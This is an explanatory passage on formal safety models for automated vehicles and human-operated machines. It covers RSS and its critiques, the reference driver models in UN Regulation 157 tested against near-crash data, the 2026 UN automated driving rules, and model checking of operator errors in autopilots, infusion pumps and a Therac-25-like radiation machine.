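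Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, translated RSS into deontic logic, the logic of obligations and permissions. Temporal logic is a poor fit for obligations because whatever is always true must be true now, whereas a driver who ought to give way may fail to do so.

The translation revealed ambiguities in the English wording. "Do not hit someone from behind" could require a car to ensure that no such collision happens, or only to refrain from deliberately causing one. The stricter duty no longer applies once a crash is inevitable. Before then, a car would violate it repeatedly, because no single action can guarantee safety far into the future. A car can meet the looser duty by taking any of its best available actions that leave a chance of avoiding the crash.

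Shea-Blymyer and Abbas added to the third rule a duty on the whole group of cars to let one of them go, because traffic comes to a standstill if drivers may not take the right of way and nobody has to give it. Their first version of the ban on taking the right of way would have obliged a car sliding out of control into a junction to make everyone else give way, so they had to discard it.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas left out the fourth and fifth rules as "too vague for formalization". That is a fair description of the rules as stated in one sentence each, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also define the fifth rule's evasive manoeuvre in equations. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas had set aside the equations of motion to study the car's high-level decisions.

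Their most serious objection is that RSS permits a car to help cause a crash between two others. For instance, a car might brake repeatedly until the car behind brakes hard and a third car hits it. RSS allows this because it checks a car against each other car separately and does not check for collisions between those other cars. The objection depends on assuming that RSS permits such crashes because it does not address them. The problem would be hard to fix, since the pairwise checks keep the calculation manageable and the inductive proof relies on them.

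### Who sets the numbers

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the parameters means balancing soundness against usefulness. If the limit on the front car's braking is higher, the proof covers more of what drivers actually do, but the gap is longer. With no limit, every car must treat the one ahead as if it were standing still, and traffic cannot flow normally. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should choose the values, because these determine what a driver, human or robotic, may assume about others. The values could differ between people and machines, and between dry roads and ice. A faster response makes the safe distance much shorter; with the response time of 0.3 seconds that Hasuo cites as an example, the distance in the table's first column falls to about 70 metres.

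Germany has set one of these numbers. According to slides from IEEE (2022), the engineering association that publishes technical standards, German rules allow an automated lane-keeping system to assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 metres per second squared. A car that assumed 8 would be less cautious than that. (Some vehicle approval rules instead compare the car with a model of a careful driver.)

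In April 2022, IEEE published IEEE 2846, a standard on assumptions about other road users. For each of a set of common traffic situations, it lists the quantities for which a safety model must assume a limit. For a vehicle ahead, the quantity is how hard it can brake. For a pedestrian crossing the road, the list includes speed, response time and how quickly the person can change direction. The assumptions must cover "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, meaning behaviour that is technically possible and happens at a credible or measurable rate.

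The standard leaves the values open. In the slides, which describe the draft at its final ballot, IEEE gives the limits as symbols without numbers and sets no criteria for passing or failing a scenario. One manufacturer could presumably assume 8 and another 10, and both would comply. IEEE says on the working group's page that the standard does not cover errors of perception and prediction or guarantee the safety of the overall system. A companion guide from IEEE (2024) describes ways to find and validate values for a particular setting.

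Published measurements do not determine what pedestrian speed a car should assume. The slides list speeds from earlier research, with averages of 1.5 to 1.9 metres per second at crossings and maximums of 4.6 for a jaywalker and 12.4 for someone running. The last figure is about the top speed of a world-record sprinter, and a car that allowed for it could hardly drive past a busy pavement. The standard for factory robots assumes 1.6 metres per second.

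Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023), in *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data*, tried to derive the limits from drone recordings of a university campus in Aachen. The recordings lasted almost three hours and captured 1,124 vehicles and 7,101 pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users. For each quantity, they took the highest value recorded. Across 328 cases of one car following another, the hardest braking by the car ahead was 2.0 metres per second squared.

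That figure is unsafe as a limit because it shows only that nobody made an emergency stop in those 328 cases. Using it in the worked example would give a safe distance of zero, and the derivation does not hold when the front car brakes more gently than the rear one. Three hours of campus traffic are not enough to show that a limit is high enough, although a recorded value above the limit would show that it is too low.

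### RSS on recorded traffic

Several studies have compared RSS with recordings of ordinary driving. *Performance and Safety Evaluation of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety in Freeway Car-Following Scenarios* (2021) used 6,146 cases of one car following another on Shanghai freeways, 223 of them safety-critical. *Efficiency performance and safety evaluation of the responsibility-sensitive safety* (2025) draws on the same driving study, describes RSS as tending to be overly conservative, and evaluates a version with a modified safe distance. *Pedestrian Safety in an Automated Driving Environment* (2025) calibrated RSS for encounters with pedestrians. Tongji University posted the two 2025 papers that year, but the research is older. *RSS Model Calibration and Evaluation for AV Driving Safety* (2021) fitted the parameters to driving in Los Angeles, using a method designed to work without large amounts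 of crash data.

Calibration of this kind can show which values fit the way people usually drive, but not how much risk is acceptable, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to decide. It also provides the least evidence about hard braking, because emergencies are rare in ordinary traffic.

Researchers were still building on RSS in 2026, mostly to evaluate other systems. *ScenePilot* (2026) generates dangerous traffic situations for testing self-driving cars. It calls the RSS distances "intentionally conservative", which suits a safety guarantee but makes it harder to find difficult test cases, so it uses shorter distances based on physical limits. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies RSS to driving functions that run on computers outside the vehicle.

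### When people react to the car

A simulator can include drivers who respond to the car being tested, which recorded drivers cannot do because the car was not there. It could also cover the very long distances needed to show statistically that the car is safe. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the rate of fatal accidents at about one per million hours of human driving and expect society to demand a rate a thousand times lower from machines. Demonstrating that rate on the road would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and engineers would have to start again after every change to the planning software.

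They argue that simulation has the same problem. Suppose engineers have validated a simulator for one driving policy, the program that decides how the car behaves, and the simulated accident probability is within one in a billion of the real one. The engineers then install a new policy that, with a probability of one in a hundred million, does something odd that confuses human drivers and leads to a crash. The simulated drivers may not get confused, because the validation did not require it. The simulator would then miss an accident risk ten times larger than its supposed margin of error, even though it was accurate for the old policy.

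A simulator's model of human behaviour can be valid for one driving policy and fail for another, because people react to what the car does. This possibility does not establish how often simulators fail in practice. Engineers can validate the simulator again for each new policy, but then they need much of the road driving that it was meant to replace.

RSS is less exposed to this problem because it assumes only that people's behaviour stays within certain limits, and it allows any reaction within them. Those limits could still shift. If drivers learned that self-driving cars always leave a long gap and brake for them, they might cut in more sharply than they do in today's recordings, much as workers grow careless around a familiar robot.

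### Learning how drivers share responsibility

In RSS, the designers decide which driver has to do what. Cosner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving*, tried to learn this from data instead. They define the safety margin between two vehicles as 0.4 metres less than the smallest distance there would be between them over the next second if neither braked, accelerated or turned. A formula limits how fast this margin may shrink. By default, each vehicle has half the responsibility for keeping to that limit, and a number γ for each vehicle raises or lowers its share. The two values of γ must add up to at least zero, so that the shares cover the whole responsibility.

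A neural network trained on recordings of traffic in Boston's Seaport district learned to set γ from an image of the scene and the vehicles' relative positions and movements. It gave more responsibility to the car behind than to the car in front, and a large share to a car waiting at a junction while another crossed. Other values of γ could also fit the recordings, since a driver may keep well back out of duty or out of preference. Cosner and colleagues therefore favoured the largest shares of responsibility that the recorded behaviour allowed.

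They then used the learned shares to correct a deliberately reckless simulated car in 120 runs of 10 seconds each. They compared this with a rule based on the worst the other vehicles could do and a rule that always splits the burden evenly.

| | Worst case | Even split | Learned split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human driving that breaks the rule | 44.0% | 8.1% | 9.5% |
| Safety violations in simulation | 0.8% | 2.5% | 0.8% |
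| Time spent off the road | 1.5% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Distance covered (the group's metric) | 290 | 309 | 308 |

The learned split matched the worst-case rule on safety and let the car cover more distance. However, in 120 runs, 0.8% and 2.5% would be one run and three runs, so the advantage over an even split depends on very few events. A program that imitates human driving generated the surrounding traffic, and the simulator argument applies to it too. The test also included no pedestrians.

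The accompanying theorem guarantees safety only if every vehicle bears its share, but the human drivers fell short of the learned rule in 9.5% of the validation data. The learned shares also describe how people in one part of Boston drove, not how the duty of care required them to drive. This difference matters when Cosner and colleagues use the shares to assign blame for crashes. In one case, a car turned onto a road in front of another, which kept accelerating until the two collided. Cosner and colleagues judged the accelerating car ultimately culpable, but acknowledged that their analysis was subjective and that others were possible.

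## Vehicle approval rules: modelling the competent and careful driver

RSS limits what a car may assume about other drivers, while vehicle approval rules use a good human driver as the standard the car itself must meet. UN Regulation 157, from 2021, describes that driver with equations. It covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive a car along a motorway and may ask the person in the driver's seat to take over. According to the copy of the text at MarkLines, the regulation limits these systems to roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. The original version also capped their speed at 60 kilometres per hour.

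The regulation requires the system to handle risks at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver" could. An annex supplies two computer models of this driver for three kinds of emergency: another car cuts in, the car ahead leaves the lane and reveals a slower one, or the car ahead brakes unexpectedly. Engineers simulate an emergency with the model driver at the wheel. If the model driver avoids a crash, the crash counts as preventable and the automated car has to avoid it too. Otherwise it counts as unpreventable, and the car only has to make it less severe. For every emergency s, the requirement is therefore:

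model driver avoids a crash in s → automated car avoids a crash in s

The regulation offers the models as guidance, so an approval authority need not apply this formula mechanically. Still, an error in the human model has a different effect here than in the factory, where the theorem did not cover a hand moving faster than V. If the model driver is worse than a real one, the requirement is too weak, and a car can fully meet it while crashing where most people would not.

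### A driver with a fixed reaction time

*Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) describes how both models handle a cut-in. The first uses fixed thresholds, and its model driver can brake but never steers. The model driver does not react until a car in the next lane moves more than 0.375 metres to either side of the middle of its lane. It then takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to get ready to brake. It brakes only if the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed, is below 2 seconds. The deceleration builds up to 7.6 metres per second squared over 0.6 seconds and stays there.

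Suppose a car cuts in at a constant speed, 8 metres per second slower than the car behind. The table shows how much of the gap the model driver closes before the two cars' speeds match.

| Phase | Duration | Gap used up |
|---|---|---|
| Perceiving the risk | 0.4 s | 3.2 m |
| Delay before braking | 0.75 s | 6.0 m |
| Braking builds up | 0.6 s | 4.3 m |
| Full braking | 0.75 s | 2.2 m |
| Total | 2.5 s | 15.7 m |

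The model driver therefore needs a gap of at least about 16 metres to avoid a collision, measured when the other car leaves its wandering zone. The 2-second condition makes no difference in this case, because a collision is only 0.8 seconds away by the time the model driver is ready to brake. With a gap of 15 metres, the model driver hits the other car at a little over 3 metres per second, and the crash counts as unpreventable.

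A person who began braking half a second sooner, and just as hard, would need only 11.7 metres. For gaps between 11.7 and 15.7 metres, this person would avoid a crash that the regulation's model counts as unavoidable. Whether a crash counts as avoidable therefore depends heavily on the two delays, but the regulation gives no source for any of the model's values. Olleja and colleagues found some background in a document from the Japanese carmakers' association.

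### A driver who anticipates

The second model uses fuzzy logic, in which a statement such as "this situation is unsafe" can be true to a degree between 0 and 1. The model predicts the other car's path, sideways and along the road, and checks whether that path could conflict with its own. If so, it calculates one score for how far the situation departs from careful, defensive driving and a second for how close it is to an accident. As long as the second score is zero, the model driver brakes in proportion to the first, up to a comfortable 4 metres per second squared, so a score of 0.5 produces a deceleration of 2. When the second score rises above zero, the deceleration can reach 6.

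The fuzzy model's maximum braking is thus weaker than the threshold model's, but it has the advantage of starting to brake early. In the example, the weaker braking would add about 0.7 metres to its braking distance, which it could offset by starting a tenth of a second earlier.

The fuzzy model came from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre and entered the regulation through an amendment. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (Mattas, Albano and colleagues, 2022) compares it with the two models in the original regulation and with RSS. In those three models, the driver either does nothing or brakes fully once there is danger. Real drivers often slow down gently beforehand to avoid an emergency. Mattas and colleagues found that adding this anticipation greatly reduced the number of situations that count as unpreventable. They also checked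 how well each model sorted situations in recorded traffic, and judged their own the most suitable of the four.

The drone recordings showed everyday driving on German motorways, whereas the regulation uses the models to judge emergencies. Even in this ordinary traffic, the fuzzy model often braked for cars that never crossed the lane marking.

### Replaying 38 near-crashes

Olleja and colleagues tested both of the regulation's current models on real emergencies from SHRP2, an American study that recorded more than 3,000 volunteers' everyday driving over two years. A search for dangerous cut-ins returned 685 events, of which three were crashes. An earlier project at the same university had reviewed 209 of the near-crashes and kept 51, excluding events at very low speed, on curved roads or with poor data, those that looked harmless on video, and those in which the driver swerved instead of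 braking or was distracted. Olleja and colleagues dropped another 13, mostly because the video was too poor to reconstruct the other car's path.

For the remaining 38 events, they marked the other car's position by hand in the front camera video and corrected the distances with radar where they could. They removed the human driver's reaction from the reconstruction, so that from the moment the driver had begun to brake, the simulated car continued at constant speed until one of the models took over. The other car repeated its original movements regardless of what the simulated car did. As a check, they also ran each event with no reaction, and 24 of the 38 ended in a crash.

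| | Human drivers | Threshold model | Fuzzy model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events in which the driver braked | 38 | 34 | 38 |
| Crashes | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Median start of braking, compared with the human | – | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |
| Braked while the other car was still wholly in its own lane | 63% | 35% | 71% |

The threshold model braked later than the human driver in 27 of the 34 events in which it braked at all. In its three crashes, the other car was moving sideways relatively fast, and Olleja and colleagues attribute the failures to the model's fixed delays. For example, in a hypothetical lane 3.5 metres wide, a car 1.8 metres wide is about half a metre from the lane marking when it leaves its wandering zone. The model driver starts to brake 1.15 seconds later. If the car drifts sideways at 0.4 metres per second, it has just reached the marking by then, but at 1.2 metres per second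 it is 0.9 metres past it. The model's response time is the same in both cases, although research on rear-end emergencies has found that people respond faster when a situation is more urgent.

The fuzzy model braked earlier than the human driver in 28 of the 38 events, and more than 2 seconds earlier in five. In one event, it braked for a car that was still two lanes away. Braking too early can make the standard unfair, even though it looks like the safer error. If a car drifts slightly within its lane and then darts across two seconds later, the fuzzy model may have slowed down at the first drift, which a competent driver would have ignored. The model then avoids the crash, so the regulation requires the automated car to prevent a crash that no careful human would have prevented. A car that brakes like this on the road could also annoy its passengers and surprise the drivers behind.

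The human drivers' record is perfect partly because the sample contained only near-crashes. However, crashes made up less than half a per cent of the original 685 events, so including them would hardly have changed the comparison. The drivers' ages matter more, since 66% were under 35, compared with 32% of licensed drivers in the United States. SHRP2 also found its near-crashes mainly by searching for abrupt manoeuvres, so it probably missed drivers who saw the danger early and slowed down gently. Excluding distracted drivers, in contrast, makes the human drivers look better.

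Olleja and colleagues conclude that the drivers in their sample were probably no better than average, and perhaps worse. This strengthens the case against the threshold model, which reacted later than drivers it was supposed to surpass. It also makes the fuzzy model harder to judge, because a careful driver ought to brake somewhat earlier than an average one, and nobody has established how much earlier. The test also covers only one of the regulation's three emergencies, only drivers who braked, and only 24 events in which a reaction was needed to avoid a crash.

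They suggest giving the models a measure of urgency, such as how soon the other car will move into the path of the one behind. They also point to a reference driver that Engström and colleagues at Waymo, the self-driving car company, published in 2024. It represents an unimpaired road user who is watching the conflict, has expectations about what others will do, and responds when events violate those expectations strongly enough to change the user's beliefs. The reaction time therefore has no fixed starting point such as 0.375 metres. A car that darts sideways should surprise this driver sooner than one that drifts, a distinction missing from the threshold model.

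Waymo's definition is also narrower than the regulation's. Researchers can check on video whether a driver was looking at the road, but "careful" includes choices made long before a conflict, such as how much room to leave.

### The regulations of June 2026

In June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations approved two much broader texts, both built on the same technical requirements. UN Regulation 185 is for countries where an authority approves vehicles before sale, and it binds those that apply it. The global technical regulation is a template that other countries, including the United States and China, can write into their own law. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), both cover systems that do all the driving under conditions the manufacturer specifies, whether or not a person has to be ready to take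 over. The template took effect as a UN text on 24 June, but Regulation 185 has not yet taken effect. In its notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave member countries six months to object, and the regulation fails only if more than a fifth of them do.

An automated driving system must be free from unreasonable risk and must still perform at least "to the level of a competent and careful human driver". The draft also stated that the system's driving "shall not cause" collisions and that the system must try to reduce the severity of any it cannot avoid. But according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft template, the text sets no quantitative performance requirements, so it has no equivalent of the 0.375 metres or the 0.75 seconds.

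Instead, each manufacturer must submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is acceptably safe. The evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and public roads, and the manufacturer must show that its simulations are credible. Authorities audit the manufacturer's safety management and may run their own tests. After the cars go on sale, the manufacturer must monitor them and report dangerous events. The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained that the texts rely more on these elements than on strict tests and pass/fail criteria, according to the forum's March session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026).

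A draft guidance document also leaves the comparison with human drivers to manufacturers. A proposed passage, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, describes the competent and careful driver as a general concept and says manufacturers should explain how they determine and apply it. They may use a reference driver, as Regulation 157 does, or judge the car's behaviour more directly, and neither approach is presumed better. The forum could adopt the guidance in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

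Under these rules manufacturers choose the numbers, whereas Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to choose them for RSS. One manufacturer could compare its car with a driver who needs a gap of 16 metres, and another could use a driver who needs 12. Each would have to defend its choice to an authority, but neither choice would break a rule.

Supporters give practical reasons for the approach. According to the June session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), carmakers' and suppliers' associations praised safety cases for leaving room for innovation. The text also had to suit very different legal systems, because European authorities approve a vehicle before sale while American manufacturers certify their own. The near-crash study, which predates the new texts, provides another argument. Regulation 157 put a formula into law for just three motorway situations, but the formula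 described a worse driver than intended, and city streets contain far more kinds of situation.

### Objections from carmakers and consumers

Carmakers and consumer advocates both object that nobody has said how to measure the human standard. In comments to the American road safety regulator on the draft, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, complains that the text does not define the baseline driver or explain how a company would demonstrate equivalence. The Alliance considers the benchmark unfinished research and would prefer to rely for now on the absence of unreasonable risk, a standard that is more familiar to American lawyers but no easier to calculate.

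Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, accepts the comparison with a human driver as a foundation but also wants objective criteria. It warns that a safety case could become a "documentation exercise" if the manufacturer alone decides whether its car is safe enough. The Alliance opposes a government review before cars go on the road, partly because it believes no country has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth this would require. If the Alliance is right about capacity, Consumer Reports has more reason to worry, because authorities would be unable to identify and reject a bad safety case.

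The ban on causing collisions requires a definition of "cause", which RSS tried to provide with equations. The Alliance calls the ban unachievable, because sensors can be blocked and other people behave unpredictably. In May 2026, the engineering association SAE proposed a case-by-case approach, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs. If the system were involved in a collision during approval testing, the manufacturer would analyse the root cause. If the system had contributed, the manufacturer would have to show that it had dealt with the problem before approval. People would therefore judge causation after the collision, without using a formula.

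The draft also required some systems to check that the person in the car is "awake" and "correctly seated" before handing back control. The Alliance supports the principle but finds both terms too vague to apply consistently. It understands "awake" as not sleeping, and notes that cameras that track a driver's gaze can work poorly in low light or when the driver wears glasses.

Monitoring is meant to catch what the safety case missed, such as other drivers responding to the cars in ways no simulation included. The motoring federation FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) calls operational experience the true test and describes the new rules as a beginning rather than a definitive validation of the technology. To compare the cars with human drivers, authorities need to know how far the cars have driven as well as how often they crash. Consumer Reports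 asks the American regulator to require both figures.

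## Operators of automated machines: checking designs against human error

The model drivers in UN Regulation 157 can only brake, whereas pilots, nurses and plant operators have many controls. Their mistakes often consist of using the wrong one or skipping a step. *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction* (Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, 2013) reviews how researchers began to study such mistakes with formal methods. Poor interaction between people and automation had contributed to the reactor accident at Three Mile Island and to the deaths of patients treated with the Therac-25 radiation machine. Engineers were already testing designs with volunteers and simulations, but these tests can miss a rare combination of events that a model checker's exhaustive search would find.

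### Checking the interface alone

The simplest technique needs no human model. Researchers describe a device's interface as a set of states, with a transition for each thing the user can do, and check properties that a usable device ought to have. Campos and Harrison did this for a syringe pump, which delivers medication according to a prescription that the operator enters. The interface had 54 states, and for every pair of states X and Y they checked this formula:

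AG (state = X → EF state = Y)

G and F still mean "always" and "eventually". A means "on every path through the model", and E means "on at least one path". The formula therefore requires that from state X, some series of events leads to state Y. It held for all 2,862 ordered pairs of different states. A nurse therefore always has a route out of any part of the menu, but the formula does not guarantee that the nurse will find it.

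A similar check on an infusion pump found a fault. The top line of the display was supposed to show one of three messages whenever the pump was delivering medication, and at no other time. The model checker returned a counterexample in which pressing a function key during an infusion replaced the correct message with a different one. A nurse who glanced at the top line might conclude that the pump had stopped. The model does not represent the nurse's behaviour, so it cannot show whether this would happen, and Bolton and colleagues advise usability experts to examine each violation.

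### Finding mode confusion

Many machines respond differently to the same control depending on their mode, and operators can lose track of which mode is active, a problem called mode confusion. Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, looks for it by describing both the machine and the operator's mental model of how the machine works as finite-state machines. A model checker then searches for a series of events after which the two do not match.

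One case concerns an airliner's autopilot. Rushby explains that in Vertical Speed mode, the aircraft climbs at the rate the pilot has set with a thumbwheel, up to the altitude set on a dial. Near that altitude, a Capture mode takes over automatically. *Model Checking Interactor Specifications* (Campos and Harrison, 2001) describes a problem from simulated flights, in which an automatic mode change led a pilot to cancel the planned altitude capture.

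The table shows how this can happen with a simplified autopilot. Turning the thumbwheel during Capture returns the aircraft to an ordinary climb with no altitude limit.

| Event | Autopilot | Pilot's mental model |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot sets an altitude and a climb rate | climbing, will level off | climbing, will level off |
| Aircraft nears the altitude | Capture, will level off | climbing, will level off |
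| Pilot turns the thumbwheel to climb more gently | climbing, no limit | climbing, will level off |
| Aircraft reaches the altitude | keeps climbing | levels off |

The required property is G (pilot expects to level off → autopilot will level off), and the third row violates it. If the pilot turned the wheel a few seconds earlier, before Capture began, nothing would go wrong, so a test flight could easily miss the problem. A model checker tries both orders. Engineers can then change the autopilot, the training or the procedure.

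The result depends on the mental model being right. Rushby suggests getting it from human factors experts or from training materials, but training materials describe what pilots should believe. The psychologist Donald Norman observed that people's actual mental models are incomplete, unstable and hard to run in their heads. Javaux tried to allow for this by starting from complete knowledge of an autopilot and letting rarely used parts fade. The faded model produced mode confusion in rare situations where pilots would need those parts.

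Heymann and Degani's algorithm starts from a model of the machine, so it doesn't require knowing what operators believe. It merges the model's states for as long as this causes no mode confusion. This produces a simpler model that an operator could safely rely on, and that designers can use to specify what the display must show. Someone still has to establish that operators read and understand the display.

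### Adding the operator's task

For some requirements, a model checker can let the operator take any action at any time. If the requirement still holds, no human behaviour can violate it, so there is no need to justify a model of how operators behave. Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu (2012), in *Generating phenotypical erroneous human behavior to evaluate human–automation interaction using model checking*, point out that this approach does not work for many safety-critical systems, since a pilot can always crash an aircraft. The approach can also produce failures that no real operator would cause.

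The alternative is to add a task model, which breaks an operator's goals into activities and finally into single actions, with conditions for when each may start, repeat or end. Human factors engineers already write such models when they design procedures and training. A program translates the task model into the model checker's language, and the checker searches the combined states of the operator and the machine.

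Checking a machine's design together with a model of its operator's task can reveal failures in which nobody makes a mistake. In one example from the 2013 review, a driver sets the cruise control and later accelerates to get ahead of a merging car. The driver then sees a red light and takes a foot off the accelerator, but the car slows only to the cruise speed and goes through the light. The task model permitted all of the driver's actions.

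Bolton and colleagues add mistakes to a correct task model by automatically replacing each action with a set of choices. The operator can perform the action, leave it out, repeat it, or do something else before it, after it or in its place. A counter records each error, and no more can occur once it reaches a maximum set by the analyst. The kinds of error come from a classification by the psychologist Erik Hollnagel, who sorted errors by how they look to an observer rather than by their mental causes.

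Suppose a nurse has to type a dose, confirm it and start a pump, whose only other button silences the alarm. If the nurse makes a single error, it can happen in 25 different ways.

| Error | What the nurse does | Example | Number of sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | leaves out a step | type, start | 3 |
| Repetition | does a step twice in a row | type, type, confirm, start | 3 |
| Jump | does another step of the task out of turn, as an extra or as a replacement | type, confirm, type, start | 12 |
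| Intrusion | silences the alarm, as an extra or as a replacement | type, silence, start | 7 |

Suppose the pump must never deliver an unconfirmed dose. A designer who expects nurses to forget the confirmation might make the start button work only after someone has pressed "confirm". This deals with the omission in the table but perhaps not with the jump. If the pump does not cancel the confirmation when the nurse types a new dose, it will deliver the second dose unconfirmed.

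Errors can also occur in sequence. With a maximum of two errors, the nurse can type the dose, skip confirming it, start the pump and then go back to confirm. Longer sequences produce more complicated behaviour, such as losing one's place entirely.

### A radiation machine that failed after one wrong key

Bolton and colleagues tested the method on a model of a radiation machine loosely based on the Therac-25. The machine treats shallow tissue with an electron beam and deeper tissue with X-rays, which require about 100 times the beam current. In X-ray mode, a spreader in front of the beam weakens it and distributes it evenly. Without the spreader, the dose can be lethal, so the requirement was:

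G ¬(beam fires ∧ power at X-ray level ∧ spreader out of place)

| Design | Errors allowed | Result | States visited | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | requirement holds | 1,648 | 0.90 s |
| Original | 1 | counterexample | not reported | 44.11 s |
| Redesigned | 1 | requirement holds | 114,708 | 47.06 s |

In the counterexample, an operator who should give electron treatment presses X instead of E. The screen shows the X-ray data, so the operator notices the error, goes back and presses E. The spreader moves out of the way at once, but the power takes a moment to drop, and the operator confirms the treatment and fires the beam before it has. In the redesign, the beam does not become ready until the power is at the right level. With this change, the requirement held with up to four errors.

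They also checked the original design under the assumption that the operator never presses X by mistake:

G (no mistaken X) → G ¬(beam fires ∧ power at X-ray level ∧ spreader out of place)

This formula held with one error allowed, so every dangerous run with a single error includes that mistaken key press. Like the robot arm's theorem, the result depends on an assumption about a person. A hospital could try to make the assumption true through training, but changing the machine makes that assumption unnecessary.

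The failure closely resembles a real fault in the Therac-25. The method therefore found a type of fault that the machine's designers had missed, although the researchers chose the example with the Therac-25 in mind.

### Errors outside the taxonomy

A proof that a design tolerates four errors covers only the kinds of error that the program generates. The 2012 method has no clock, so it cannot generate actions that start too early, start too late or end too soon. It also leaves out errors in which an operator does two things at once. If an operator reaches a situation for which the task model has no next step, the checker stops exploring that path. Real operators would improvise, start again or give up, and any of these could lead to an accident.

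The choice of error taxonomy affects which failures a method finds. Bolton, Molinaro and Houser (2019), in *A Formal Method for Assessing the Impact of Task-based Erroneous Human Behavior*, compare the 2012 method with one that generated lapses of attention. The attention-based method had found that a practitioner could enter a wrong value into a pain medication pump, which then delivered the wrong prescription. Neither method could find the failure the other had found, so an engineer who used only one could have had a valid proof for a machine that was still dangerous.

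The 2019 method combines the two taxonomies. It lets any activity or action start, end, restart or stall when it should not, and lets the operator enter or remember a wrong value. When limited to at most one error, it found both failures and confirmed that the proposed redesigns prevented them. Nobody has shown that the combined taxonomy includes everything an operator might do.

The other obstacle is the memory and time that the checks need. In the 2012 method, the number of states grew exponentially with the number of errors allowed, and a test with two actions in the task, 16 available actions and up to eight errors exceeded the computer's 16 gigabytes of memory. In the 2019 method, the number of states grows roughly linearly with the number of errors, but much faster for larger tasks. Each additional error added about 56 states for a task with one action, 4,500 for two actions and 30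 million for four. Checking the redesigned pain pump for a single error took nearly three hours and involved 1.2 billion states.

*Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* (Gelman, Feigh and Rushby, 2013) combines model checking with simulation to look for situations in which automation surprises pilots. Simulation can handle larger systems than model checking can.

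### Learning a small driver model from ACT-R

When a model checker generates errors from a list, it doesn't represent why an operator would make them. It has the nurse skip a step because omissions are on the list, whether or not the nurse had any reason to forget. Cognitive models describe how operators choose their actions, so errors can result from those choices. Curzon and colleagues modelled a cash machine user whose main goal was to get cash and who might stop once they had it. Using a theorem prover, they found that the user could walk away without the card. They then proved that the machine can prevent this error by returning the card before it dispenses the cash.

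That model contained only a few rules. Psychologists and computer scientists have also built cognitive architectures, which are general computer models of human thought. SOAR simulates reasoning, short-term memory and long-term memory. ACT-R separates knowledge of facts from knowledge of how to do things. In each cycle, typically 50 milliseconds long, it takes in what the simulated person perceives and selects one rule that determines the next thought or movement.

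According to *How to Formally Model Human in Collaborative Robotics* (Askarpour, 2020), these architectures are hard to use in verification. They have no formal definition that a verification tool could read, and translating them takes a long time and specialist training. They are also so detailed that the number of states explodes unless someone simplifies the architectures first. Existing translations either apply to a single case or simplify arbitrarily.

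Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025), in *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, avoid the translation by learning a small model from the behaviour of a large one. They started with an ACT-R model of a driver following another car. The learning program gave this simulated driver sequences of inputs. Each input was one of four levels of time headway, which is the gap to the car ahead divided by the driver's speed. The program recorded how the driver accelerated or braked and which rules the driver used. It treated two sequences as leading to the same state if the driver then responded in the same way to all the further inputs the program tried.

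The program then compared the machine with the ACT-R simulation on random inputs and used any difference to improve the machine. The final model had 13 states and 52 transitions, one for each headway level in each state. Another program used this model to construct a controller that accepts the driver's choice, issues a hint or brakes. The controller is guaranteed to keep the car behind the one in front.

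The guarantee applies to a driver who behaves like the 13-state machine. That machine always responds in the same way to the same history, whereas ACT-R can include random variation. Random testing may also have missed other differences between the machine and ACT-R. Hajnorouzi and colleagues plan to run each controller with the full ACT-R model and relearn the machine from any failures, but they have not yet done this for the driving example. Doing so would make the machine more like ACT-R, but not necessarily more like real drivers. No real drivers took part in the study, and the researchers say that tests with people are still needed.

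### Do operators make the predicted errors?

Ordinary model checking can show that an error would be dangerous but not how often operators make it. Bolton, Zheng and Kang (2021), in *A formal method for including the probability of erroneous human task behavior*, added probabilities, as designers of shared-control wheelchairs do for their users' commands. They took them from a method for estimating human reliability, in which analysts rate nine working conditions, such as training and time pressure. The chance of an error at each step is

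P = 10^(C + as² + bs + c)

where s is the number of conditions that improve performance minus the number that worsen it. The other letters are constants, fitted separately for observing, interpreting, planning and carrying out an action.

Bolton and colleagues tried this on two cash machines and assumed that s was 4, because most people know how to use one. The formula then gives a 1.3% chance of an error of interpretation. With s at 0, the chance would be 7.5%, so the results depend strongly on the analysts' ratings.

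An exact calculation of the probabilities ran out of memory after more than 24 hours on a computer with 128 gigabytes. Simulating 25,000 random runs instead took 37 seconds, but this gives a statistical estimate rather than a proof. On the machine that dispenses cash first, the simulated user left the card behind in 4.5% of runs. Experiments by Ratwani and Trafton had found that people forget this kind of final step about 5% of the time when the design encourages the error.

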